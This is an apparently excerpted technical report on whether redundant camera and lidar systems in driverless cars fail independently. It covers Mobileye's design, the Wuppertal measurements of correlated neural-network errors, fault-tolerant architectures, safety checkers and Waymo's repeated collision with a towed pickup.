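They then tried to reproduce some of the failures from simulation with a real car, using a powerful torch as the light and cardboard boxes in place of people and vehicles. With strong light on both sensors, 92% of the failures happened again. The figure was 82% for a turned lidar, 80% for a displaced one, and about 60% for a partly covered or dirty camera lens.

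Security researchers have also shown that a physical object can escape detection by both camera and lidar.

The car has to know exactly where each sensor points. Vibration and heat can shift cameras, lidars and radars, and one bad pothole can move several of them. If only one sensor has moved, separate camera and radar-lidar systems handle this better than a fused system, because the system without that sensor still has a correct picture. Separating the systems does not help if a mistake in the factory's calibration procedure affects every sensor.

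Sensor data also has to be matched in time. If lidar data is a tenth of a second older than the camera image, an oncoming car closing at 30 metres per second appears three metres from its true position. Separate world models avoid merging mismatched data, but an error in a shared clock can still cause errors in both. In simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, a delay in the information reaching the planner was enough to raise the odds of a collision.

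Mobileye builds its map from short descriptions of lane markings, kerbs and poles sent by the cameras in ordinary customers' cars. According to the 2017 paper, the driverless car uses its own cameras to find its position on this map, then uses the map to convert flat image positions into places on the road. If roadworks have moved a lane and the map is out of date, the camera system may put a stopped vehicle in the wrong lane. The radar-lidar system can check for this error only if it works out the lanes without the same map. It also cannot fully back up the camera system at traffic lights, because only cameras detect colour.

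Mobileye's two world models feed the same kind of driving decisions, so they protect against errors in perception but not against a wrong decision based on a correct model. Mobileye checks each model separately against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its set of rules for keeping safe distances given the worst plausible behaviour by other drivers. It aims for zero accidents caused by its planning, because a car that follows the rules should never be to blame for a crash. The rules still depend on assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake. If that assumption is too optimistic for an icy road, both checks would allow the same unsafe distance.

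### How far Mobileye has got

Mobileye's chips are far more common than cars with its separate camera and radar-lidar systems. Mobileye's *Pioneering physical AI* reports 250 million systems shipped, nearly all of which assist human drivers rather than drive the car. Mobileye sells the camera half of True Redundancy as SuperVision, a hands-free driver-assistance system. *Robust Vision Systems* lists independent camera and radar-lidar systems among the features of Mobileye's more automated products.

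Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA uses Mobileye's self-driving technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. MOIA had recently begun testing a driverless version of the ID. Buzz van in Los Angeles, Stumpf reported in November 2026 in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*. Mobileye also plans its own service, with about 100 robotaxis in one large American city from 2027 and about 17,000 within five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026).

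In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require a driverless car to fail no more often than human drivers do and to avoid unreasonable risks. Whether two separate systems meet the first requirement depends on how often both miss the same object. Mobileye does not appear to have published that figure. It says on its safety pages that the two systems' chances of a miss can be multiplied together, and its 2017 paper and 2024 lecture assume that the misses are independent or nearly so.

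Measuring the correlation between the two systems' failures would take a small fleet a long time. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours, ruling out a correlation of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours of driving in which the two never fail together. The first 100 robotaxis, each driving 15 hours a day, would need five and a half years to drive that many hours, while a fleet of 17,000 would need 12 days.

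Somebody would also have to notice the objects that both systems missed, and comparing the two reveals only those that one missed and the other detected. The method Mobileye already uses to label its training data could partly solve this. Software reviews a recorded drive afterwards, when it can use later images taken closer to the object and data from a more powerful lidar than customers' cars carry. If that lidar is also weak in fog or against dark clothing, the review will miss some of the same people.

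## The Wuppertal experiments: do separately trained networks fail together?

Mobileye multiplies the miss rates of its two systems, which is valid only if their errors are unrelated. For years hardly anyone tested this assumption on learned models. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers published from 2011 to 2018, none of which focused on defence against common-cause failure. In 2021 Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of small neural networks that classify images.

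### Pairs with less and less in common

Their first two sets of pictures were public. The first was 145,600 handwritten letters from EMNIST, each 28 by 28 pixels. The second, CIFAR10, has 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes. A network makes an error when it chooses the wrong class, for example by reading a "g" as a "q".

The networks were simple, with two convolutional layers to detect local patterns such as edges and a final layer to choose the class. Gottschalk and colleagues trained them in pairs and varied whether the two networks learned from the same images or separate ones, whether they had the same architecture or one had an extra layer, and whether they used the same formula or different ones to draw the random numbers from which training starts. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

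| What the two networks shared | Letters: ρ | Letters: average accuracy | Photographs: ρ | Photographs: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and starting formula | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and starting formula only | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of the three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture or the starting formula made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation, but statistical tests still rejected independence for every pair. When one of the two letter networks in the bottom row misread a letter, the other misread it too in about 62% of cases, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

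Training on separate data did not make joint errors rarer either, because the networks trained that way were less accurate. By the formula for joint failure, the share of images that both letter networks got wrong was about 6.5% in both the top and bottom rows. For the photographs, the share rose from about 22% to 26%.

### Training networks to disagree

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to train the networks to make mistakes independently. Ordinary training adjusts a network to give the correct class a high probability. To this they added a penalty for shared mistakes. When one network chose a wrong class, the penalty grew with the probability that the other network gave that class. A weight set how much the penalty counted against ordinary accuracy.

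A mild penalty helped a little. With two letter networks and a weight of 7.5, the correlation fell to about 0.5. The accuracy of the pair's combined answer, found by adding the two networks' probabilities, rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. A much heavier weight of 200 reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

The same happened with five networks. At a weight of 100 the average correlation was 0.43, and one of the five classified only 39% of letters correctly. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalizing the correlation itself, which pushed it below zero but improved the group even less. Low correlation is easy to get from a bad network, since random guesses produce errors unrelated to the other networks' errors, but a network that guesses is useless as a backup.

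### Five views of the same digit

The last experiment imitated a car with several sensors. It used 3D-MNIST, a dataset that represents handwritten digits as three-dimensional point clouds. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated every digit by each of five fixed angles and flattened each result into a picture, so that each of five networks always received the view from its own angle.

Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation between their errors more than anything else that left the networks useful. The correlation averaged about 0.25 without special training, and the penalty for shared mistakes brought no further benefit. A single network was right about 75% of the time, while at least one of the five was right 97% of the time, so the share of digits that all five got wrong was about eight times smaller than the share that a single network got wrong. When five networks were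 given the same letter, the reduction was only about twofold.

The gain was still much smaller than it would have been if the networks' errors were independent. Five networks of this quality would then all be wrong on about 1 digit in 1,000, but these five were all wrong on 3 in 100. At least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, compared with the 90% expected with independent errors.

### How much testing independence would save

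Gottschalk and colleagues wanted to find out whether redundancy could make testing practical. They started from German traffic in 2019, when there were 4 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. They assumed that the public will expect a driverless car to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors may account for half of the permitted risk. This allows one fatal perception error in 5 billion kilometres.

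To show this with 95% confidence, the car must drive about three times as far, 15 billion kilometres, without such an error. At one labelled camera frame for every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion frames. If workers on the German minimum wage take five minutes to label each frame, the labelling costs about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. These are the most favourable assumptions, and the least favourable ones require 15,000 times as many frames.

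Suppose the car has two perception networks and is in danger only if both fail in the same kilometre. If they fail independently, each can fail as often as once in about 71,000 kilometres, because both would then fail in the same kilometre about once in 5 billion (71,000 squared). Showing that the networks meet this rate takes about 260,000 kilometres for each, or 52 million frames for both.

With a correlation of 0.01, each network can fail at most once in 50 million kilometres, and the two tests together need 37 billion frames. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation for correlations from the experiments.

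| Design | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two networks, ρ = 0 | 52 million |
| Two networks, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Two networks, ρ = 0.25 (as with five views of a digit) | about 920 billion |
| Two networks, ρ = 0.58 (as with separately trained letter networks) | about 2.1 trillion |

Above a correlation of about 0.4, testing the networks separately takes more data than testing the pair as a whole. Adding a third network reduces the data required if all three are nearly independent, to 1.5 million frames at a correlation of 0 and about 5 billion at 0.01.

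### What it costs to prove independence

A developer who wants to test with 52 million frames must first show that the correlation is no more than about 1 in 71,000. The study's most important result is that showing this takes roughly as much data as the direct test it was supposed to replace.

This is because a measured correlation becomes precise slowly. After *N* kilometres of joint testing, its margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.6 divided by the square root of *N*. Shrinking that margin to 1 in 71,000 takes about 14 billion kilometres, even if the true and measured correlations are both exactly zero. That is nearly as many as the 15 billion needed for the direct test.

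The formula isn't needed to see this, because the correlation depends on how often both networks fail together, which is the same event the direct test counts. If the networks are independent, this happens once in 5 billion kilometres.

A developer could aim to prove only that the correlation is below 0.01. If each network fails once in 71,000 kilometres, this takes about 21 million kilometres without a joint failure. The pair could still fail as often as once in about 7 million kilometres, which is 700 times the target rate.

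Even a statistical model that allows for dependence between sensors, such as the beta-binomial model in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, needs data on joint errors to estimate how strong that dependence is.

Gottschalk and colleagues suggest making each test cheaper, for example by using simulated images or by having a stronger network label real ones instead of a person. The stronger network's labels are a good check only if it does not share the errors of the network under test, so this method also depends on how correlated the two networks' errors are.

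### Newer measurements

The Wuppertal networks were tiny even for 2021 and misclassified 9 to 34% of letters and photographs. Five views of a digit are also a poor substitute for a camera and a lidar. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their values of ρ do not apply to a car, but researchers have since measured error overlap in settings closer to driving.

In the most relevant study, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera network and a lidar network over the same recordings of real streets from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and noted which of them detected each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their figures give the following miss rates and correlations.

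| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because they include every labelled object, even distant and half-hidden ones. A detection also counts only if its outline, viewed from above, overlaps the true one enough, so a camera network that detects a pedestrian but misjudges the distance scores a miss. The study scored each frame separately, whereas a car approaching an object has many frames in which to detect it.

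Different sensors clearly help. Close to the car, the correlation between errors is only 0.16, well below that of any pair of Wuppertal networks trained normally on the same pictures. Nobody knows whether it would stay that low in much better networks, but if it did, both networks would still fail together about one sixth as often as a single network fails. The correlation is highest beyond 50 metres, and a car at motorway speed needs more than 50 metres to stop.

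The best new evidence on networks that share a camera comes from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which compared seven detection networks on 2,000 scenes recorded in CARLA, a driving simulator. A rough calculation from its results gives a correlation of about 0.7 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of the same family, and about 0.2 for FCOS and SSD, which have quite different designs. Architecture therefore mattered much more than it did in Wuppertal, where the two designs differed by a single layer.

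Some errors were common to everything tested in the Wuppertal experiments. One detector was right about 81% of the time, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. At least one of five different detectors was right 96% of the time, so all five were wrong in about 4% of cases. Five independent detectors of similar quality would all have been wrong in well under 1 case in 1,000. One detector with five cameras spread over 1.2 metres reached only 90%.

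Results on traffic signs are similar. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three networks of different design on the same German road signs. The best network was right on 98.13% of test images, and a majority vote of all three was right on 97.88%. If the networks' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 99.7%, with a seventh of the errors it actually made. Giving more weight to the safer and more confident networks raised the vote's accuracy to 98.40%.

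Researchers have begun to account for overlapping failures when they calculate the reliability of such systems. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, consider it unlikely that networks fail independently and include a dependency factor in their reliability model. They find that two networks can be more reliable than three, since a two-network system can give no output when its networks disagree.

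Large language models are further from driving, although Waymo's car contains a model trained with one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three models on 568 questions and reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations measure the size and direction of errors, so they are not directly comparable with ρ. The models are also no longer current.

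The newer studies therefore confirm the main finding that learned models make errors together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, though how much more often varies greatly with sensor, design and distance. All the driving figures come from single images or recordings. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied 72 kinds of disturbance to camera and lidar data, first in recordings and then in a moving Volkswagen Passat. Some disturbances that looked mild in the recordings made the real car leave its lane, and others that badly disturbed the network's output had little visible effect on the driving. Two networks that share 5% of their errors on images may therefore share a larger or smaller proportion of the errors that cause crashes.

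### Why learned models make the same mistakes

Engineers know in advance what a healthy hardware part produces, such as a steady voltage, a regular timer signal or a fixed answer to a self-test, so they can build a monitor that often detects faults with a shared cause. Nobody can give a monitor the correct description of a street before the car gets there, so a weakness shared by two trained models usually goes undetected.

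Training data is the first shared cause of failure. Of the three factors in the Wuppertal experiments, only changing the training data lowered the correlation between the networks' errors. Even the separate images used for training came from the same collection, with the same habits of handwriting and the same gaps. Two companies that record ordinary traffic will likewise both end up with thousands of pedestrians in daylight and few in dark coats on unlit roads. A voltage sensor detects the failure of a power supply that two computers share, but no such sensor detects a kind of pedestrian missing from two training sets.

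Some scenes are also hard whatever the training data, as Eckhardt and Lee described for human programmers. In the study by Cao and colleagues, both networks missed 82% of distant pedestrians who reflected only a few lidar points. A distant person covers few camera pixels and returns few laser points, so both sensors record little information. A worn connector may also fail only in certain conditions, such as strong vibration, but then the data stops arriving and the computer can detect the gap.

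Hard scenes can make two models wrong at the same moment, but for the models to give the same wrong answer, the scene has to contain a misleading cue. Gao and colleagues found that a 20 km/h sign was often read as 70, an easy mistake because 2 and 7 have similar shapes. A network trained mostly on images of pedestrians on pavements and crossings may similarly learn to rely on the surroundings to recognise them, and so may any other network with similar training. A comparator that would detect a flipped bit misses this kind of error because the two networks agree.

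Developers also rarely train a network from scratch. They often adapt a *pretrained* model, one that has already learned general features from a large collection of data. Two networks adapted from the same model may both inherit its weaknesses. Kim and colleagues give an extreme case: a Llama model that accepts images and the text-only Llama model on which it was based chose the same wrong answer in 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The nearest counterpart in hardware is a design flaw in a chip used twice. Engineers can look for such a flaw by running calculations with known results, although this too can miss one that appears only in rare conditions.

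The contrast with hardware is not perfect. Possenti and colleagues point out that a frozen camera frame or a delay can corrupt the data before the car merges it, and that dirt, wear and a slightly displaced sensor can together look like ordinary clutter in the scene. Each still has a physical cause that a suitable check might detect, for example by comparing when frames were taken.

A car could monitor its networks' confidence and slow down whenever it is low. This would catch some errors, but the networks would share most of the errors it missed. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight equal groups by the two networks' confidence. For the letter networks that shared no data, architecture or starting formula, the correlation between their errors was 0.27 in the least confident group and at least 0.98 in the four most confident. On the photographs, it rose from 0.23 to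 0.99.

Some of these confident errors may be mislabelled images, which any good network would appear to misread. The rest are dangerous because if two networks are both almost certain that the unlit road is empty when it is not, they agree with high confidence, just as they would if it were empty.

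## Four architectures compared: voting, checking and falling back

If two networks agree that an unlit road is empty, the car drives on, but if its channels disagree, it needs a rule for choosing between them. In *majority voting*, several channels do the same job and the car follows the majority, as with BMW's three braking channels. In *doer/checker/fallback*, one channel drives, another judges its plans, and a third takes over if the checker rejects them. Mobileye's Primary–Guardian–Fallback is one version.

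*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares one voting design and three checking designs for a Level 4 car on a motorway. The researchers work at the University of Florence and at TTTech Auto, a Vienna company that analyses safety architectures for clients. They used a mathematical model and did not test a car. The model treats each channel as a unit that works until it fails, and calculates how often failures end in a safe stop and how often in a loss of control.

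### Four ways to respond to a failure

In the model, a channel can fail either silently, when it stops sending commands, or erratically, when it sends wrong ones.

In *triple modular redundancy*, the voting design, three channels with different software each do the whole job, from sensor data to steering commands. Two identical voters, simple enough for engineers to verify completely, compare the results. Different programs rarely choose exactly the same path, so the voters accept paths that are similar enough.

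Three working channels can still produce three different plans, like the three lane curves in Mobileye's example. If a box lies in the middle lane, one channel may plan to pass it on the left, another to pass it on the right, and the third to brake. The voters then send nothing, and the car performs a stored stop, which it planned in advance and carries out without new instructions.

The *channel-wise doer/checker/fallback* architecture follows a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* explains the proposal. A main system drives, and a fallback system continuously plans a safe stop. A monitor compares both plans with its own picture of the surroundings. Two simple decision units pass on the main system's commands unless the monitor rejects them.

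*Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback* gives each driving system its own checker. The main system and its checker form one layer, and the backup system and its checker form another.

AD-EYE has a main channel that drives and a second channel with two separate parts. One part uses simplified perception to set and continuously update limits that the main channel must respect. The other plans a stop along paths that engineers have validated beforehand.

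| Design | The channel in control goes silent | It sends a wrong command | Its checker goes silent | The fallback goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The other two continue the trip | The other two outvote it | No checker | No fallback |
| Channel-wise | The fallback stops the car | The monitor rejects the command and the fallback stops the car | The car performs the stored stop | The main system stops the car |
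| Layer-wise | The backup layer stops the car | The checker rejects the command and the backup layer stops the car | The backup layer stops the car | The trip continues |
| AD-EYE | The fallback stops the car | The command breaks the limits and the fallback stops the car | The car performs the stored stop | The main channel stops the car |

It usually takes two failures to make a car lose control. The voters pass on a wrong command if two channels make the same mistake, or if two channels are silent and the third errs, because there is no other command to compare with. In the channel-wise and layer-wise designs, a wrong command reaches the wheels only if a faulty checker approves it. AD-EYE protects its main channel in the same way, but nothing checks its fallback.

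### Which design came out best

Drago and colleagues assumed that each complex part (a driving channel, checker or fallback) fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. They assumed that voters and other simple selectors fail a tenth as often, and only by going silent. In their model, common causes account for 12.5% of complex-part failures. Of the failed complex parts, 30% become erratic and the rest go silent. The stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. These values come from preliminary estimates and from guidelines agreed with an industry working group.

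Each of the three measures of success had a different winner:

- Layer-wise checking was the safest over 35,000 hours, meaning that it was the least likely to have lost control by then.
- Voting kept the car running longest on average, provided that working channels disagreed no more than once in 100,000 hours. At one disagreement in 10,000 hours it was the worst design on both of these measures, because the car kept resorting to the stored stop.
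- AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop if every car drove until something ended its service.

Layer-wise checking and AD-EYE can each come first on a different measure of safety because a car that is still driving counts as safe. Suppose that after 35,000 hours, 20 of every 100 cars with one design are out of service, five of them because they lost control. With another design, 60 are out of service, eight of them because they lost control. The first design has more safe cars so far, 95 against 92. But a quarter of its out-of-service cars lost control, compared with about an eighth for the second.

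Layer-wise checking and voting keep the car driving after some failures, which gives further failures time to accumulate. The model exaggerates this weakness because it leaves out repairs. By 35,000 hours, which is more than six years at 15 hours a day, each complex part has a 30% chance of having failed. The chance is about 1 in 7,000 over one day, which is how long a robotaxi might drive between depot visits.

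The results are better for comparing the designs than for predicting how often they crash. In the channel-wise design, a silent monitor triggers the stored stop, which fails 15% of the time. Silent monitors alone would make a car lose control about once in a million hours. TTTech Auto's target for a Level 4 car is one failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 15 hours a day would lose control through a silent monitor every two or three weeks, while the target allows one failure of any kind in about four and a half years. To meet the target, the designs would need much more reliable checkers or a better stored stop.

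### Why shared causes seemed to help

Drago and colleagues also varied the share of failures that come from common causes, from 5% to at least 15%. Raising this share made the average car last longer in every design, although the effect was almost negligible for voting with frequent disagreements. It hardly changed the split between safe and dangerous endings.

Much of this follows from how the calculation is set up. As in the beta-factor model, a part's total failure rate stays fixed, so each extra shared failure replaces an individual one. If a car stops as soon as any one of three parts fails, roughly as in the channel-wise design, and all failures are individual, the three parts together fail 3 times in 100,000 hours. On average, the first failure comes after about 33,300 hours. If 12.5% of each part's failures are shared, the car has only 2.75 failure events in 100,000 hours, because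 one shared event disables all three parts. The average time to the first event then rises to about 36,400 hours.

In a real car, a shared power supply adds a way to fail without removing the old ones. If the shared failures were added to the individual ones, the first failure would come after about 32,000 hours, sooner than with no shared causes.

The fixed total failure rate does not explain the result for designs that can drive on after a failure. A pair of parts that needs only one working lasts 150,000 hours on average if the parts fail independently, and 100,000 hours if they always fail together. Shared causes should therefore shorten the pair's life, even with a fixed total. Yet Drago and colleagues report longer lives with shared causes for voting and layer-wise checking too, so something else in the model must contribute. One possibility is that the model stops applying shared causes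 to the last surviving channel. Individual failures make up only 87.5% of that channel's total failure rate, so leaving out the rest would make it last too long.

### What a constant failure rate leaves out

A constant failure rate means that a part is equally likely to fail in any hour of driving. This assumption is reasonable for flipped bits, and acceptable for connectors that wear, if workshops replace them before they age. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out ageing. The assumption fits a learned model much less well.

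A network that misses people in dark coats on unlit roads makes that error only when it encounters them, so its risk on an empty motorway at noon may be close to zero. Such errors are also more common than breakdowns. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of test drives in which the human driver had to take over, which attributed 14% of these events to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies.

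In the model, a failed channel stays failed, so the rest of the car can detect its silence or reject its commands. A network that has just missed a pedestrian works normally a second later, and a self-test would find no fault. It also keeps producing output when it misjudges a scene, so all such errors are erratic failures. When Drago and colleagues raised the erratic share of failures from 10% to 50%, more cars lost control under voting and layer-wise checking. Layer-wise checking, the safest design over 35,000 hours, was the most sensitive to this change.

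The model also applies the same common-cause share to every design, whether or not its channels use similar networks. In the street recordings that Cao and colleagues analysed, the lidar network missed 58% of the objects that the camera network missed, far more than the 12.5% in the model. In the model, a checker approves a dangerous plan only after the checker has failed. But a checker that has not failed would also approve a plan to drive through the person in the dark coat if it could not detect that person.

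### The checker's dilemma

A checker needs its own way to perceive the road. If it relies on networks like those in the driving system, it will miss many of the same things. If it uses simple rules, engineers can verify it, but it will either stop the car too often or miss dangers that its rules cannot represent.

Hanselaar and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the chipmaker NXP surveyed ways to resolve this dilemma. The simplest checker uses the driving system's own world model. It can reject a plan that would hit a pedestrian in that model, but it cannot protect a pedestrian the model has missed.

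A checker with its own simplified world model can detect some of the people the driver missed, but it can also make the car brake hard for objects that aren't there. The rate of false alarms per plan has to be extremely low because the car makes new plans so often. If a checker examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it interrupts the trip about once every 28 hours of driving.

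Comparing the two world models directly is even more sensitive, because the outputs of different perception systems constantly differ in unimportant details. In another design, the driver plans only through space that is free in both world models. This avoids most emergency stops for phantom objects, but the car drives more cautiously.

Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) argue for a simple checker in *Synergistic Redundancy*. They point out that a detection network usually decides whether an object exists and what it is in one step, so it can miss an object entirely because it has trouble classifying it. Their safety layer uses a lidar program that groups nearby points into obstacles without classifying them. The layer runs alongside Baidu's Apollo and overrides it when Apollo misses an obstacle that endangers the car. In simulation, the combination behaved predictably while conditions stayed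 within the lidar program's stated limits.

The guarantee requires accepting those limits. A distant person in dark clothing may return too few laser points for a program that groups them to detect. Such a program also cannot tell a plastic bag from a stone or predict that a child may follow a ball into the road. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a simple controller that can do everything a driverless car needs without essentially duplicating the whole driving system.

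### Testing checkers on learned drivers

Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet, ran an early test on real streets. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to plan a car's path by imitating 300 hours of expert driving. A rule-based check then rejected any path that exceeded the car's physical limits, broke a traffic law or came too close to the predicted position of another road user. When a path was rejected, the car generated simple alternatives, such as keeping its distance or stopping, and took the acceptable one closest to the network's path.

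They simulated the car on 80 hours of recorded city driving that they had kept out of the training.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The rules prevented 95% of the collisions and made overly passive driving 29.5% more frequent. They helped even networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which were unsafe alone. Many of the network's mistakes, such as cutting corners or treating a bus as car-sized, were easy to write rules against. The network and its rules then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the rules were in control about 7.9% of the time.

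These numbers are out of date as a measure of the planner's quality. One collision every 217 miles would be intolerable today, although Vitelli and colleagues counted any gap under five centimetres as a collision. The limits of the test are still relevant. The network and the rules both used the car's own list of perceived objects, and the simulation took its other road users from the same recorded data. A pedestrian missing from those data would also have been missing from the simulation, which could not have counted a collision with them. The 95% therefore measures protection against bad plans and does not measure protection against failures to detect people.

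Hanselaar and colleagues tested errors in perception as well as in planning. Their Safety Shell has two or more complete channels, each with its own world model and planner. It checks each plan against every world model. It then calculates how much time is left before emergency braking could no longer prevent a predicted crash, and bases its decision to wait, change channels or brake on that time.

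In one simulation, the preferred channel places a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel correctly detects the person about to cross. According to the second channel's world model, the car has 1.6 seconds left before it must brake hard. The Safety Shell is set to consider the second channel when 1.5 seconds remain, so it waits another tenth of a second in case the preferred channel corrects its error. The error remains, so the car switches to the second channel's plan and continues the trip safely.

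They deliberately inserted errors at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. This table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Inserted error | No checker | Checker with its own world model | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel misses an object | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First two channels miss the same object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
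| First two channels make the same wrong prediction | 78% | 72% | 72% | 0% |
| First two channels plan a dangerous path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two channels could not protect against a crash when both missed the same person. They could still prevent a crash when both planners chose dangerous paths, because both world models contained the danger and the car could brake. The third channel prevented every crash because Hanselaar and colleagues left it free of errors. A real third channel might miss the same person as the other two, and the researchers know of no method for measuring how much channels differ from one another or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap.

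The Safety Shell's clearest advantage was in handling false alarms. When the second channel reported a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane, the ordinary checker braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to the car's limit, and ended the automated trip every time. The Safety Shell continued every trip and braked at 0.2 metres per second squared on average. It isn't limited to choosing between a good driving system and a crude emergency stop, but it requires another complete driving system.

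*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, describes a newer design that adds a path without AI. It uses two kinds of monitor. The first compares the objects that different AI models detect within a zone around the car, and this zone grows with the car's speed. It ignores objects outside the zone, because comparing everything would cause too many unnecessary alarms. The second monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car is meant to switch from the AI models to a lidar program that groups points and classifies the groups by size and shape, for example treating a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

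Researchers tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one test, they placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the Volkswagen's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model did not classify it as any kind of vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

In another test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor's training data included no such posture, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the AI on the recorded scene, the system recognised the person and no longer raised the alarm.

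These demonstrations give no rate of missed dangers or false alarms. Aslam and colleagues have also not yet tested the switch to the path without AI, the part that would help most if all the networks were wrong. The switch depends on the anomaly monitor, which is a learned model and used only the camera in these tests. If a person in a dark coat barely shows up in the camera image, the monitor may detect nothing unusual either. The car would then not switch to the lidar program, even if that program could detect the person.

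### The checks in use on commercial systems

Waymo says its AI-based validation layer uses reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI. The layer blocks any proposed path that breaks its limits or risks a collision. A learned checker can represent more situations than SafetyNet's rules, but it can have its own blind spots.

The checker's independence depends on where its information comes from. Waymo stated in an earlier description that its world decoder produces both the car's path and signals for validating that path, so at least some of the checker's information comes from the model it checks. The checker can use this information to stop the car from running a red light that the model has recognised. This information does not help with a pedestrian the model has missed, unless the checker also gets information from elsewhere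 or the separate collision avoidance systems step in.

Waymo considers a checker essential. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, and notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

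NVIDIA sells carmakers an end-to-end driving model, Alpamayo, alongside a more conventional perception and planning system that it says is safety-certified. Another layer of NVIDIA software applies fixed rules and includes automatic emergency braking. The fixed rules make this checker's response predictable once an object is in its world model, but the perception software that provides their input may still fail to put the object there.

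Road tests alone cannot show that such a combination is safe enough. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues say developers must demonstrate a failure rate of about one per 10 million to 100 million hours, and propose combining road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars in service. Simulation can provide evidence on missed pedestrians only if it includes people whom the car's own sensors and networks failed to record.

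## Waymo's 2026 recalls: the same mistake in many cars

Some mistakes get past simulation, road tests and checkers, and appear only once the cars carry the public. On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explained two months later that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup pointed one way and moved another. Two human drivers would be very unlikely to hit the same pickup within minutes of each other, but both Waymo cars ran the same software and met the same unusual sight.

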